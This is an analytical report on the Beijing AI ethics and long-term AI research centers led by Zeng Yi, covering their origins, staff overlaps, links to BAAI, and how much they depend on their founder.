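# How far Beijing's AI ethics and long-term AI centers depend on their founding researchers

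## What are these centers, and who founded them?

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (the Ethics Center) and the Center for Long-term AI (the Long-term Center) are research bodies in Beijing. The Ethics Center works on ethical principles and governance for AI in general, while the Long-term Center studies systems that might one day match or exceed human abilities. Zeng Yi (often written Yi Zeng in English-language sources), a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded and directs both. He also heads two newer AI safety organisations in Beijing.

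That arrangement raises the question of key-person dependence, or how much of its work, money or standing an organisation would lose if one person left. Answering it requires some knowledge of what each body is and where it came from, but the record is patchier than one might expect for organisations this young.

### The institutions around them

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's national academy for the natural sciences. Unlike most Western academies, it is also a large employer, with research institutes across the country that have their own laboratories and graduate students. It also advises the state, and its Academic Divisions, the body of elected members, backed a task force under Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University whose work led to the academy's *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019). The academy's Institute of Automation (CASIA), in Beijing,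 employs most of the people who appear in the centers' work.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate organisation despite its similar name, is a state-backed developer of AI models and a meeting place for researchers. It says it was founded in November 2018 and describes itself as a non-profit institute whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. Zeng also once directed an ethics center there.

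### The Ethics Center

The Institute of Automation hosts the Ethics Center, whose stated purpose is to link efforts around the world so that AI develops for the good of humanity and ecology. The center lists three lines of research: comparing the many sets of AI principles in circulation, building platforms that help developers avoid technical and ethical risks, and building technical models of ethical AI. Its description of itself doesn't include a founding date or a founder's name.

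The Ethics Center most likely grew out of an earlier body, the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, or ChinUK. On 24 April 2019 the same website carried the Ethics Center's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), a short post that placed ChinUK at the Innovation Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Ethics Center's current description reuses the post's sentence on ChinUK's "characteristic contribution", and the first item of the research plan is identical. The current description does, however, have the center linking efforts worldwide, where the post had China and Britain linking "Eastern and Western wisdom".

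ChinUK formally launched on 4 November 2019, according to the Ethics Center's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). It seems to have been Zeng's ethics post at the Institute of Automation for some time afterwards. TU Wien DIGHUM's undated biography, *Yi Zeng*, lists him as director of ChinUK at the institute and does not mention the Ethics Center. By 29 January 2023, he was signing documents as the Ethics Center's director.

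The Ethics Center probably took shape between late 2019 and January 2023, when the group widened a bilateral project into an international one and kept ChinUK as one of its networks. This is an inference from wording and job titles. The center and ChinUK may instead have existed side by side from early on and shared a text.

### The Long-term Center

The Long-term Center's founding date and host are both missing. Its earliest firmly dated document is *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which it wrote and the Ethics Center put on its website in January 2023. Two pieces of evidence suggest the Long-term Center may be older. The Ethics Center announced that recordings of a 2022 workshop on cross-cultural AI ethics were on the Long-term Center's video channel, but the channel could be newer than the workshop. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023)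 credits researchers from both centers with a survey of 1,032 people that ran from May to July 2021, but the paper was published in March 2023 and may well use the researchers' affiliations at that time.

The best clue to which institution hosts each center is the author list of a survey they published jointly in April 2023. The list names the Institute of Automation as the Ethics Center's parent but gives no parent for the Long-term Center. That center also has its own web domain and e-mail addresses, which Zeng gave as his contact details in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. This doesn't settle whether the Long-term Center is a legally separate organisation or a name that members of Zeng's laboratory use for part of their work.

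The long-term AI center's subject is clearer than its status. The January 2023 principles concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at the human level in every cognitive function, and superintelligence, meaning AI above that level. The drafters treat both as forms of life. They say such systems should not harm people, and should respect privacy and obey the law. They also say humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for their own benefit, unless coexistence puts human existence at extreme risk. This is much more speculative than the Ethics Center's work of comparing principles and building governance tools. That difference may be one reason for having a second name, but no source gives the reason.

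### The two later bodies

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) studies AI safety and long-run risk, according to the Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University. The lab says the institute is supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology and draws on research teams from several universities and institutes. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), dated April of that year, identifies Zeng as the institute's founding dean.

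The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment works on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems safe and under control when they are more capable than people. The Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile* lists more than 50 researchers on its staff.

| Body | Earliest firm date | Host, lead or supervisor | Zeng's title |
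|---|---|---|---|
| ChinUK | Launch on 4 November 2019 | Institute of Automation, with a Cambridge partner | Co-director |
| Ethics Center | In existence by January 2023; founding date unknown | Institute of Automation | Founding director |
| Long-term Center | In existence by January 2023; founding date unknown | Unknown | Founding director |
| Key Laboratory | Public unveiling in March 2025 | Institute of Automation | Founding director |
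| Beijing-AISI | In existence by April 2025 | Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology | Founding dean |

### Zeng Yi

Zeng researches brain-inspired AI, which tries to model software on biological brains. He told TIME (2023) that the idea came from a Steven Spielberg film his professor showed in his first AI class, which made him want to build a robot that could love the human species. He hopes that a system close enough to a human brain would also have a sense of morality.

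Zeng directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Institute of Automation and is chief scientist of BrainCog, the lab's open-source software platform. He was previously deputy director of the institute's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, according to an older version of his web page. The state has long supported this field. Hannas and Chang, two analysts of Chinese technology policy, trace Chinese efforts to join neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999, and note that a 2006 national science plan ranked brain science and cognition among its top priorities. Zeng therefore had an established scientific career in a favoured field before he had an ethics center.

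He grew more concerned about the risks of AI around 2016, and in 2019 he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, a set of guidelines for research, use and governance published on 25 May (Ethics Center, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019). This timing fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) account, which traces Chinese institutional work on AI safety to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

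BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists Zeng as joining the science ministry's national governance committee for AI and a World Health Organization expert group in 2019, and a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics in 2020. In 2021 he began chairing the committee that handles information technology and AI within the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own ethics structure. He later joined the United Nations advisory body on AI. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) still introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation.

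### One founder or several?

ChinUK, the only one of these centers with a launch announcement, had two founders. Zeng led the Chinese side, and Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led the British side. At the launch ceremony, Price exchanged the memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, then vice-president of the Institute of Automation, so the institute is also a party to the arrangement. The Ethics Center still lists Price as "Co-founding and Honorary Director" of ChinUK.

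No comparable announcement has been found for the Ethics Center or the Long-term Center, so the evidence for who founded them is people's titles. Zeng calls himself founding director of the Ethics Center on his current page. His paper with Sun, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) profile *Yi Zeng*, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* list him as founding director of the Long-term Center, and the last of these lists all four of his Beijing posts. Such biographies usually come from their subject, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but nobody else claims the title. Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, who drafted the symbiosis principles with him, are listed there as senior research fellows.

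The evidence therefore points to Zeng as the one founder of the two centers, and to Price as the foreign co-founder of ChinUK, the project that came before them. Lu, Sun and the few others whose names recur on the centers' publications are better thought of as a founding group who were present from early on, in posts that Zeng's leadership created or shaped. Price could count as a founder of the Ethics Center only through ChinUK, and he has no title at the center.

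### How a Chinese research group forms

Chinese institutes and universities, like those in many other countries, organise much of their science in groups led by a principal investigator, a senior researcher who sets the group's direction. A research body with one person at its head is therefore not unusual in itself. The principal investigator applies for grants, uses them to hire engineers, postdoctoral researchers and assistants, and selects master's and doctoral students, whose theses usually fall within the group's programme. The institute provides formal appointments, rooms and payroll.

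Researchers list the right to supervise graduate students as a rank on their profiles. The Liu Chao Lab's page *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* labels two professors on the lab's team "PhD Supervisor" and an associate professor "Master's Supervisor". The lab is named after its head, Liu Chao, who is also a deputy director of the Key Laboratory. Zeng holds a similar position, with a laboratory and a professorship at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's institutes train their graduate students through the university.

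A group like this tends to become concentrated around its head without anyone planning it. His name goes on most of the papers, the staff owe him their jobs, and the same people run any center or website the group opens. Finding that pattern around Zeng would only show that his centers grew out of a laboratory. Stronger evidence that the centers depend on him would be a lack of people whom someone else recruited, who bring in their own grants or supervise their own students. Such people could continue a line of work if the principal investigator left, and an organisation that presents itself as an international center or a city-level institute needs them more than a laboratory does.

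### Durability, independence and weight

Dependence on one person can matter in three different ways, and a body may do well on one count and badly on another.

*Durability* is an organisation's capacity to keep working after its founders leave. ChinUK is only a partial example, because its British co-director has changed but Zeng has been the Chinese director throughout. Price was the founding British co-director from 2019 to 2021, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a colleague at the same Cambridge centre, now holds the post. The collaboration continued with another joint workshop in 2022, and in 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presided over the launch of a new international research network (Liu Chao Lab, 2025).

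*Independence* is the freedom to reach and publish conclusions that supervisors, funders or sister bodies may not share. The Ethics Center's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports a survey that the two centers ran together in April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Of the 566 people in China they surveyed, about 33 percent favoured a pause of some kind and 31 percent opposed one. Publishing that much support for a pause took some freedom in a country where, by the Carnegie Endowment's account, safety ranks behind economic growth. But the survey was not a hard test of independence, because the centers were reporting other people's opinions. They also stressed that 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for large models used in public-facing services, a finding that hardly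 challenged a government that was writing its own AI rules. The centers could not act as a check on each other either, since they ran the survey jointly and Zeng was the first author for both.

*Weight* is an organisation's influence, as distinct from its leader's personal standing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a study of how students at elite Chinese universities see AI risk, gives a small example. When comparing its results with earlier polling, it credited the Long-term Center with the survey in which 27.4 percent backed a pause on systems beyond GPT-4, though it introduced the center as an organisation run by Zeng. Zeng's briefing to the United Nations Security Council is a much larger event, but the UNIDIR profile lists it among his personal distinctions, next to his place on TIME's list of influential people in AI. Such an invitation counts towards a center's weight only if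 the center could expect another one under a different director.

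## Who runs and staffs the centers?

The Ethics Center's staff page, *Team*, lists 21 people: Zeng as director, five collaborating fellows abroad, seven research fellows, seven student fellows and one academic secretary. It lists no deputy director, board or advisory committee. Ten of the 21 are at the Institute of Automation, and six are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Nineteen of the 21 people listed are "fellows," ranging from foreign professors to a research intern, so the job titles printed after their names are a better guide than that label to who works at the center.

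### The Ethics Center's staff in Beijing

The seven research fellows are the closest thing the center has to a permanent research staff, and all of them work at the Institute of Automation. Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Ruan Zizhe and Tang Xuan are research engineers, Zhao Dongcheng and Sun Kang are assistant professors, and Huangfu Cunqing is listed without a rank. The page shows no salaried posts at the center, so the fellows probably draw their salaries from the institute and hold their fellowships as additional roles.

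Most of these posts are fairly junior. Assistant professor is the lowest professorial rank, and research engineers are usually on a separate technical track, where they build software and run projects. Supervising doctoral students generally requires a higher rank than either. Unless Huangfu is an exception, Zeng is the only person on the Beijing side of the roster who is an associate professor or above, the ranks from which a deputy director would normally come.

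At least one of the research fellows, Dongcheng Zhao, also trained under Zeng. According to *Dongcheng Zhao*, Zhao did a doctorate at the Institute of Automation with Zeng as adviser, then became an assistant professor in Zeng's laboratory. Zhao's research interests include brain-inspired language models, AI alignment and spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of biological neurons. This career path is normal, and it doesn't show that the other six came the same way. But Zhao is not an example of someone recruited by a senior scientist other than Zeng, and the roster has no clear example of such a person in Beijing.

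The student fellows, who make up a third of the roster, are five doctoral candidates, one master's candidate and one research intern. The page doesn't list their supervisors. Most of the fellows will probably leave within a few years because their places end when they finish their degrees. Some may stay on as staff, as Zhao did.

The operations team has one member, the academic secretary, who also works at the institute. One administrator could hardly handle the accounts, contracts and hiring of an independent organisation with 21 people. The institute's own offices or Zeng's laboratory probably do much of that work, which would fit a center that exists inside an institute and has few, if any, employees of its own.

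The roster is undated, and at least one entry looks stale. It places the philosopher Vincent Müller at Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, but the World Internet Conference's *Contributors and Members of AI Safety and Governance Program*, the credits of a December 2025 report, lists him at Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany. Three of the roster's student fellows still appear under the university in those credits, so the page is unlikely to be more than several years out of date. Someone who joined recently or a recently appointed deputy could easily be missing. The roster is therefore better evidence of who has belonged to the center than of who does not belong to it now.

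### The foreign fellows and the China-UK centre

Besides Müller, the collaborating fellows are Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Danit Gal, both affiliated with Cambridge. This group has some of the seniority that the Beijing side lacks. Lütge directs his university's Institute for Ethics in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a programme director at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and was the founding executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

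None of the five collaborating fellows relies on Zeng for a main job, so they are the most independent people on the roster, but the center also can't rely on them for its daily work. A fellow in Munich or Pretoria might comment on a draft or speak at a workshop, but the roster lists no duties, and the title may be little more than a courtesy.

There is better evidence of activity in the work of the World Internet Conference. This international organisation is based in Beijing, and its initiators include Alibaba, Tencent and two Chinese internet agencies. A July 2025 document from its AI safety and governance programme, *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program*, lists Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the two leads and Lütge as one of 12 invited experts. Müller contributed to the programme's December report, in which a different person represented the Munich university. Ruttkamp-Bloem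 and Gal appear in neither document.

Three of the five foreign fellows had a documented connection with Zeng's work in 2025, and one of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, shared the lead. This shows that Zeng still works with some of the people on the Ethics Center's roster, though none of this work was for the center itself.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is also the British co-director of ChinUK, the only one of these bodies in which someone from outside the Institute of Automation shares the top post. Formally, this limits how much ChinUK depends on one person.

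It is much harder to tell how much the British co-director decides. In the July 2025 list, Ó hÉigeartaigh's entry includes the co-directorship, while Zeng's lists his posts at the Ethics Center and Beijing-AISI but omits ChinUK. An undated biography from GESDA, a Geneva science and diplomacy foundation, describes Zeng as ChinUK's director rather than co-director. The Ethics Center's roster lists Ó hÉigeartaigh only as a collaborating fellow. No staff list or budget for ChinUK has been found, so the joint directorship may be a long-running partnership between two researchers and their institutions, with nobody employed under ChinUK's name.

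### One writing group under three names

The World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, proposes a governance system centred on the United Nations. Its credits group the contributors by institution, so it is a good test of how far the bodies share the same people.

Five people appear under a joint heading for Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the Key Laboratory: Zeng, Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Huangfu Cunqing and Wang Zhengqi. All but Wang are also on the Ethics Center's roster.

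The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences has a separate entry with seven names, three of which match student fellows on the Ethics Center's roster. The two entries together list 12 people, seven of whom are on the roster. Judging by the layout of the credits, these 12 and two employees of the World Internet Conference appear to form a writing group of 14, half of whom are on the roster.

Two of the center's foreign fellows also took part outside the writing group, Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-lead and Müller as an expert. In total, nine of the 21 people on the roster contributed to the report. The matching relies on romanised names, which different people can share, but the institutions also match, except for Müller, who changed universities. Several false matches in so small a group would be surprising.

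These credits name three organisations under a joint heading, but the heading covers one small group and doesn't indicate who belongs to which body. The Ethics Center isn't named, even though it supplied, in a sense, most of the people in that group. The credits are therefore evidence of one team at work, but very weak evidence that Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory can each field a team of their own.

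Part of the overlap may have an innocent explanation, since Zeng co-led the programme and the leader of a report often asks his own staff and students to draft it. The credits also list around 60 experts and contributors from more than 40 other organisations, including companies such as Tencent and Lenovo and universities from Hong Kong to Brazil. The report was therefore not the work of one laboratory, although its drafting seems to have depended heavily on Zeng's group.

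### The Long-term Center, Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory

The evidence for the other three bodies is more indirect. Beijing-AISI has a "Leaders and Scientists" page, but the names below come mainly from researchers' affiliations on two papers. No staff page was found for the Long-term Center.

Scientific papers usually list each author's institutions, and one author can claim several. Authors declare these affiliations themselves, and an affiliation need not involve a contract or a desk at the institution. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 16 authors and argues that people and future superintelligent systems should shape shared values together. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 21 authors and presents a safety test for large language models.

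Each paper has seven authors who list "Long-term AI" as an affiliation, presumably a shorter name for the Long-term Center. Four people are on both papers, which makes ten in total. Six of them are on the Ethics Center's roster: Zeng, Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Zhao Dongcheng, Sun Kang and Ruan Zizhe. The other four, Zhao Feifei, Wang Yuwei, Sun Yinqian and Zhang Qian, also list Zeng's laboratory. These ten names are the closest thing to a staff list for the Long-term Center, and none is from outside the Institute of Automation. The 2025 paper also had five authors from a company and two other universities, none of whom listed the Long-term Center.

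Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory have many more people. Across the two papers, 25 authors list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation and 26 list the Key Laboratory. Most of them also list Zeng's laboratory on at least one of the papers (21 of the 25 for Beijing-AISI and 22 of the 26 for the Key Laboratory).

The following table combines these affiliations with the Ethics Center's roster, the December 2025 credits and Beijing Normal University's list of the Key Laboratory team. It identifies the leaders from biographies that give Zeng's titles, including Responsible AI UK's. The staff counts are the number of names found, including Zeng's except in the Ethics Center's row.

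| Body | Leader | Deputies | Core staff | Shared names, besides Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Center | Zeng Yi | None on the roster | 7 research fellows | All the research fellows except Tang Xuan appear in a row below |
| Long-term Center | Zeng Yi | None identified | 10 names | Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Zhao Dongcheng, Sun Kang, Ruan Zizhe |
| Beijing-AISI | Zeng Yi | None identified | 27 names | Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Zhao Dongcheng, Sun Kang, Huangfu Cunqing |
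| Key Laboratory | Zeng Yi | Liu Chao | 31 names, out of more than 50 researchers | Lu Enmeng, Fan Jinyu, Zhao Dongcheng, Ruan Zizhe, Huangfu Cunqing |

The shared names in the last three rows are those also on the Ethics Center's roster. Besides Zeng, only Lu, Fan and Zhao Dongcheng are linked to all four bodies. Zhao Feifei is linked to the other three but is not on the Ethics Center's roster, possibly because the roster is old.

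These numbers probably overstate the overlap at Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory, because Zeng is an author of both papers and a sample of his papers will include many of his own staff. About 20 of the Key Laboratory's researchers remain unidentified, and many of them could work for its partner universities. The sample is more informative about the founding group, since it shows the same few people choosing among the four names to suit the occasion.

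### Staff from outside the Institute of Automation

The clearest evidence of senior people who don't work for Zeng comes from the Key Laboratory. Its deputy director, Liu Chao, is a professor in the Faculty of Psychology at Beijing Normal University. The Liu Chao Lab also lists three core research fellows from the same university: Wang Yin, Chen Qinghua and Tang Honghong. Liu and Wang have both won support from national schemes for outstanding young academics, and Wang's is a competitive research fund.

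These four have their own employers, and at least some have their own funding and students, so they could keep a line of work going without Zeng. Their expertise also differs from that of his laboratory. A psychologist can contribute something to a project on human values that another computer scientist could not.

The 2025 paper adds Yang Yaodong and Liang Yitao of Peking University and Wang Lei of the company Wenge Technology, who all list the Key Laboratory as an affiliation. Yang and Wang also list Beijing-AISI. Yang was already executive director of Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance, according to the World Internet Conference's July 2025 list. With the four from Beijing Normal University, this makes seven people at the Key Laboratory whose main employer is not the Institute of Automation.

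The evidence for Beijing-AISI is broader but vaguer. According to the Liu Chao Lab, the institute has invited core research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beijing Normal University, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research body. The lab also calls Beijing-AISI a "new type" of research and development institution, a Chinese policy term for institutes with more freedom over hiring and funding than traditional state institutes. Such an institute could well rely on teams from other institutions instead of employing a large staff. In its own short profile, Beijing-AISI mentions unnamed "partners" who are helping to build safety evaluations and safer foundation models.

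An invitation to collaborate is not the same as a job, though, and the description doesn't name the teams' members. The December 2025 report allows a partial check. Its contributors include two people from Peking University, two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and one from Tsinghua, all listed under their home institutions. No one is listed from Beijing Normal University. Only the five-person group around Zeng is listed under Beijing-AISI's name. Members of the invited teams may work with the institute on other projects, but they did not present themselves as part of it in this report.

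### Do the partner researchers work there regularly?

Yang's entries show that a printed affiliation can mislead. On the 2025 paper with Zeng, he listed Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory alongside his university. Both World Internet Conference documents list him under Peking University alone. This suggests that he uses the Beijing bodies' names for joint projects and does most of his work elsewhere, which would make him more a collaborator than a member of staff.

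The 2026 safety test gives more reason to doubt that the partner teams regularly work at Beijing-AISI. The work was labour-intensive, covering 94 categories of risk and reporting results for 22 language models, and its website and code repository carry Beijing-AISI's name. If researchers from several institutions regularly worked there, some would probably be among the paper's authors. None of the 21 authors lists Peking University, Beijing Normal University or Wenge. Twenty list the Key Laboratory, 20 list Beijing-AISI, and all but one list Zeng's laboratory on this paper or on the earlier one.

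The two papers suggest that the partners helped to set out the ideas and Zeng's laboratory built the product, but one project isn't enough to be sure. Liu's group may be running psychological studies for the Key Laboratory that are unrelated to testing language models, and Peking University's researchers may publish their share separately.

The one author who doesn't list Zeng's laboratory on either paper gives Beijing-AISI as a sole affiliation. The institute may have hired this person directly, and the two author lists show no other clear case of this. In 2025 Lu and Fan listed Zeng's laboratory along with the newer bodies, but by February 2026 they had dropped it and kept Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory and Long-term AI. They may have changed employers, or they may just have shortened a long list.

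Zeng also changed his contact details. He gave an Institute of Automation address on the 2025 paper, but a year later he and Zhao Feifei, the two corresponding authors, both gave Beijing-AISI addresses. At least the founding group now receives professional mail at Beijing-AISI.

Some of the apparent growth in staff is probably relabelling. The 2025 paper lists four people whose only affiliations were Zeng's laboratory and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, which suggests that they were students. One of them also appears on the 2026 paper, with Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory as added affiliations, so both bodies gained a name without adding anyone to Zeng's group.

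The same doubt applies to the people with links to all four bodies. Lu, Fan and Zhao Dongcheng can't be working full time for four organisations, and it seems more likely that each has one job with several affiliations. It is fairly clear that they do regular work, whichever organisation's name they do it under. Liu's team has formal, specific titles at the Key Laboratory, but there is little evidence of what they do there. Employment contracts, a grant held jointly with Zeng's laboratory or a paper led from Beijing Normal University under the Key Laboratory's name would be much stronger evidence than a title.

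## How are the centers connected to the Beijing Academy of AI?

The Ethics Center and the Long-term Center were connected to BAAI mainly through Zeng Yi, and neither seems to have been a branch of it. Zeng directed an AI ethics center at BAAI from about 2019 until at least late 2020, while keeping his post at the Institute of Automation. By mid-2022 he was appearing in public as director of the Ethics Center instead, and other people have since led BAAI's work on safety.

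### A small project finds a larger host

The group's ethics work began outside BAAI. In December 2018 Zeng, Lu and Huangfu published *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a workshop paper on how the many sets of AI principles relate to one another. All three gave the Institute of Automation as their employer. Zeng also listed the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research center that the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, runs at Peking University. None listed BAAI, which the city's science commission and Haidian District had launched that November, according to Beijing Daily.

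Six months later, BAAI led the release of the Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as lead drafter. The endorsers included the Institute of Automation, Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry alliance. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) mentions Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of that alliance and quotes Zeng as "BAAI director". He did not run BAAI, so this was probably short for his title at its ethics center. If so, the center already existed in May 2019.

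The earliest firm evidence of the center is from 31 October 2019, when Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's president, told the academy's annual conference that it had set up a research center for AI ethics and safety, according to Huanqiu's report (2019). He listed the center among the achievements of BAAI's first year but gave no founding date. It therefore opened between November 2018 and October 2019, and by May 2019 if Xinhua's phrase refers to it.

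Four days after Huang's speech, Zeng launched ChinUK. The memorandum for that center was with the Institute of Automation, not BAAI. Danit Gal, now one of the Ethics Center's foreign fellows, was on the speaker list for the BAAI conference and also spoke at ChinUK's first workshop. Zeng was thus building ethics centers at two institutions at the same time, with some of the same guests.

### One center with three names?

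Zeng's biographies give three English names for the BAAI center. Tsinghua CISS, the university's center for security and strategy, and the Berggruen Institute call it the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance, in biographies with almost the same wording. GESDA calls it the center for "AI Ethics and Safety", which matches the Chinese name that Huang used. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge (LCFI) and an older version of Zeng's own page use "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development".

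These biographies are undated, but the other posts and projects they list suggest when they were written. The "Governance" version mentions the national AI governance committee, which Zeng joined in 2019, but not ChinUK or his UNESCO role, so it was probably written that year. GESDA's version includes the UNESCO role, so it must date from 2020 or later. LCFI's version credits Zeng with leading work on a set of principles on AI for children, which MERICS (2021), a German research institute on China, dates to September 2020. "Sustainable Development" therefore seems to be the latest name.

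This was most likely one center whose name changed. Each biography lists Zeng as director of a single BAAI center. "Governance" and "Safety" could be two English versions of one Chinese title, but "Sustainable Development" is too different to be a loose translation. BAAI may have renamed the center as Zeng took up the United Nations' development goals, or it may have opened another center and closed the old one. The title "founding director", which appears with "Sustainable Development", fits either explanation.

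It is also unclear who worked at the ethics center, since Zeng is the only person these sources name. At the October 2019 conference, BAAI opened a data center directed by Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's academic vice-president. This suggests that BAAI sometimes created a center by giving a title to a professor whose main job was elsewhere. The ethics center may have been little more than Zeng, some help from his own laboratory and BAAI's name, but there is no staff list to confirm that.

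### What each side gained

Part-time work was normal at BAAI. The academy had chosen 69 "BAAI scholars" by the end of October 2019. Huang said that it supported key researchers while protecting the interests of the institutions they came from. In 2021 it had 94 part-time scholars and more than 160 full-time staff, according to Beijing Daily. It is unclear whether Zeng was one of the scholars, but keeping his job while running a BAAI center would not have been unusual.

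The arrangement gave BAAI an ethics function within its first year. Huang told the conference that the Beijing AI Principles offered a "Beijing plan" for guiding AI development, a useful claim for an institution backed by the city. The work also had some credibility abroad. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, an issue of an English-language newsletter, questioned what BAAI was adding to leading technical research but made an exception for its work on ethics and safety.

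BAAI gave Zeng's group a much larger platform. On their own, three researchers with a workshop paper could hardly have persuaded China's leading universities and technology companies to endorse a set of principles. BAAI could also bring ethics to officials' attention. Its 2019 conference drew more than 1,500 researchers, a vice-minister of science and a vice-mayor of Beijing, and one of its nine specialist forums covered AI ethics, safety and governance.

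In return, BAAI got some of the credit. The MERICS timeline attributes the children's principles to BAAI alone, although Zeng led the work. He was still using both affiliations in November 2020, when the title page of his slides for *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* listed the Chinese Academy of Sciences first and BAAI second.

No source shows whether BAAI paid Zeng, funded his students or gave the center an office, so it is unclear how much he gave up when the arrangement ended. The setback would be modest if he lost only a title and a conference stage, but losing several salaries could have forced the group to look for another sponsor.

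### The apparent end of Zeng's appointment

No dated announcement of Zeng's departure from BAAI has turned up, so the evidence consists of how he was introduced. *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*, a June 2022 China Daily report by Zhang Zhihao, described him as a professor at the Institute of Automation and director of its Ethics Center. The Ethics Center therefore existed at least seven months before the January 2023 document that names Zeng as its director.

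His own web page changed similarly. The older version lists him as founding director of the BAAI center, and the later version names the Ethics Center instead.

BAAI was meanwhile holding ethics events with other partners. On 1 June 2022 it hosted a forum on AI ethics and governance, with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and a body called the Center for AI Governance as co-organisers. I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022) lists a moderator from the Tsinghua institute and six speakers, but mentions neither Zeng nor a BAAI ethics center. Zeng may still have been involved, since the LCFI biography also lists him as a chief scientist at I-AIIG.

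The strongest evidence is the list of signatories to a joint statement on AI safety, which Chinese and Western scientists signed near Oxford in October 2023. The list, published by Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research (AIR), identifies Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's former chairman, as an adviser to BAAI. It gives no BAAI title for Zeng, only his laboratory and his ethics center at the Institute of Automation. Responsible AI UK's more recent biography of Zeng is detailed enough to include his seats on ethics committees, but it doesn't mention a BAAI post either.

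Zeng had likely stopped working regularly at BAAI, probably between November 2020 and June 2022. His post there was once prominent enough to appear near the top of his web page, but several later descriptions by different publishers omit it. These omissions don't prove that he resigned or that BAAI removed him. Biographies leave out minor posts, and at least one list from 2025 left out ChinUK while Zeng was still its co-director. An unpaid title can also lapse without anyone recording the date.

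It is not known why Zeng left BAAI. One possible source of tension is that BAAI builds large AI models, and by 2021 it had released Wudao, which has more than a trillion parameters. In Shen Qiusha's May 2023 interview for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Zeng explained why he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He complained that companies were all moving into large models while few people talked about how to prevent the risks. That would have been awkward for the head of ethics at a model developer to say. But the interview came almost a year after he had begun to appear without the BAAI title, so it is poor evidence of why he left.

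There is no sign that the BAAI center was active after he stopped using the title. BAAI may have closed it, renamed it again, or kept it in name only.

### Who leads safety work at BAAI

BAAI kept working on the subject. In October 2023 it helped launch a national committee on AI security governance with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and China's national computer emergency response team. Global Times reported that the committee started with 58 member organisations. In March 2024 BAAI initiated a closed-door dialogue in Beijing between Chinese and foreign scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). Zhang Hongjiang, by then chair of BAAI's academic advisory committee, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both had formal roles in the dialogue.

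BAAI is also one of the CnAISDA member institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The institutions' tests cover a range of risks, from content that the government considers harmful to China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, according to the study.

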